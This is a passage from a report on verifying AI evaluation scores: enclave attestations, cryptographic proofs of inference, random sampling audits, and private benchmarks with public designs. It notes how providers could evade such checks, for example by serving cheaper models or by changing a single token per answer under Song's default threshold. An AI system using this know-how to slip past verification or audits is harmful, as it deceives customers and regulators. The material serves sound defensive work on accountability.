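A verified score is of little use to customers or regulators if the developer then serves a different model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing. It could use a smaller or more heavily compressed model, skip layers, drop part of the context, reduce the reasoning budget, or return a cached answer to a similar question. Some of these changes leave the weights untouched, so a commitment should cover the system prompt and settings as well as the weights.

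In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model also runs inside an enclave when it answers users. The enclave looks up the attestation from the test and loads the weights only if their hash matches. Each reply comes with an attestation linking it to the tested model and its score. Secure GPUs keep the overhead low enough for everyday use.

A provider using cryptographic proofs would reuse the commitment to the model's weights that it made for the test. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to Maverick's weights, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees this as a way for evaluators to confirm they are testing the model customers get.

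Proving every reply would take far too much computation, but South and colleagues suggest that users or auditors could demand proofs for a random sample of replies afterward. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it. The provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose, and it has to keep enough information to prove them later. Numerical differences could also make an honest provider fail a strict check. If the integer version disagrees with the served model on 6.8% of tokens, independently each time, the two would produce the same 100-token reply less than once in 1,000 attempts. Agreement is probably higher on a model's own, more predictable text, but the check could still fail.

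Song's system avoids this by checking random pieces of the original floating-point computation, with an allowance for rounding. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, affect nearly the whole computation. The default threshold is therefore reasonable for catching a provider that cuts costs, but someone who wants to falsify a test result may need to change only one token per answer. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work needed for the proof by a factor of about 6.6.

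Other methods take much less computation but need more access to the model, so they suit open-weight models better than closed ones. An auditor can compare a fingerprint of the model's activations with one from a second run, but this requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to a record of the computation and then reveal a small part of it. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12, but the revealed part includes some of the weights.

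### What a verified score leaves open

At best, these methods establish that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. They don't show that the model is the developer's strongest. A hash identifies one set of weights and gives no information about the developer's other models. Outsiders can't tell from two hashes whether the models are nearly identical or were built years apart. Evaluators with employee-like access could help by checking that the hash matches the model that staff use most.

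Verification doesn't improve elicitation either. An enclave would attest to a model's low score from a single attempt without tools just as it would to the model's best score. Poor elicitation may be more common in sealed tests, because an evaluator who can't read the transcripts won't notice that the model keeps misinterpreting an instruction. One solution is to give the evaluator a few weeks to work with the model on practice items inside the secure system, and to seal only the final run.

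Developers could also repeat a test and publish only the result they prefer. The enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues used keep no data between runs, so they can't count earlier ones. But the researchers' design already includes a public log of results. If the enclave also had to record the start of each run in that log before it decrypted the test, an abandoned or unpublished run would leave a visible entry.

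Finally, a verified score is only as informative as the test. An attestation makes a score on a saturated benchmark credible, but the benchmark is still too easy. If the test is secret, outsiders can't check whether the items are hard enough or whether the answer key is right.

### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, a group led by Stanford researchers (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends a compromise, which is to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is an account of which ability the benchmark should measure, with evidence that the scores do measure it.

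The proposal is modeled on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Among AI benchmarks, Stanford's HELM publishes both its content and its design, so developers can train on it. Scale AI keeps the data for its SEAL leaderboards secret and describes the tasks only broadly, so outsiders largely have to trust the company. The face recognition tests run by NIST, the American standards agency, are closer to the proposal because they use secret images but follow published protocols.

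Truong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with the SAT. A student leaves the exam remembering a few questions at most, while a test through an API gives the developer every question in full. Secure hardware works well with the published design because the enclave protects the questions, while the design gives outsiders some reason to care about the score.

Publishing the design won't reveal a wrong answer key, as the errors in FrontierMath's private questions showed. A second group of experts could review the private content under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator could also publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could check the questions against the hash and look for mistakes in the key. The evaluator would then have to keep paying for new questions.
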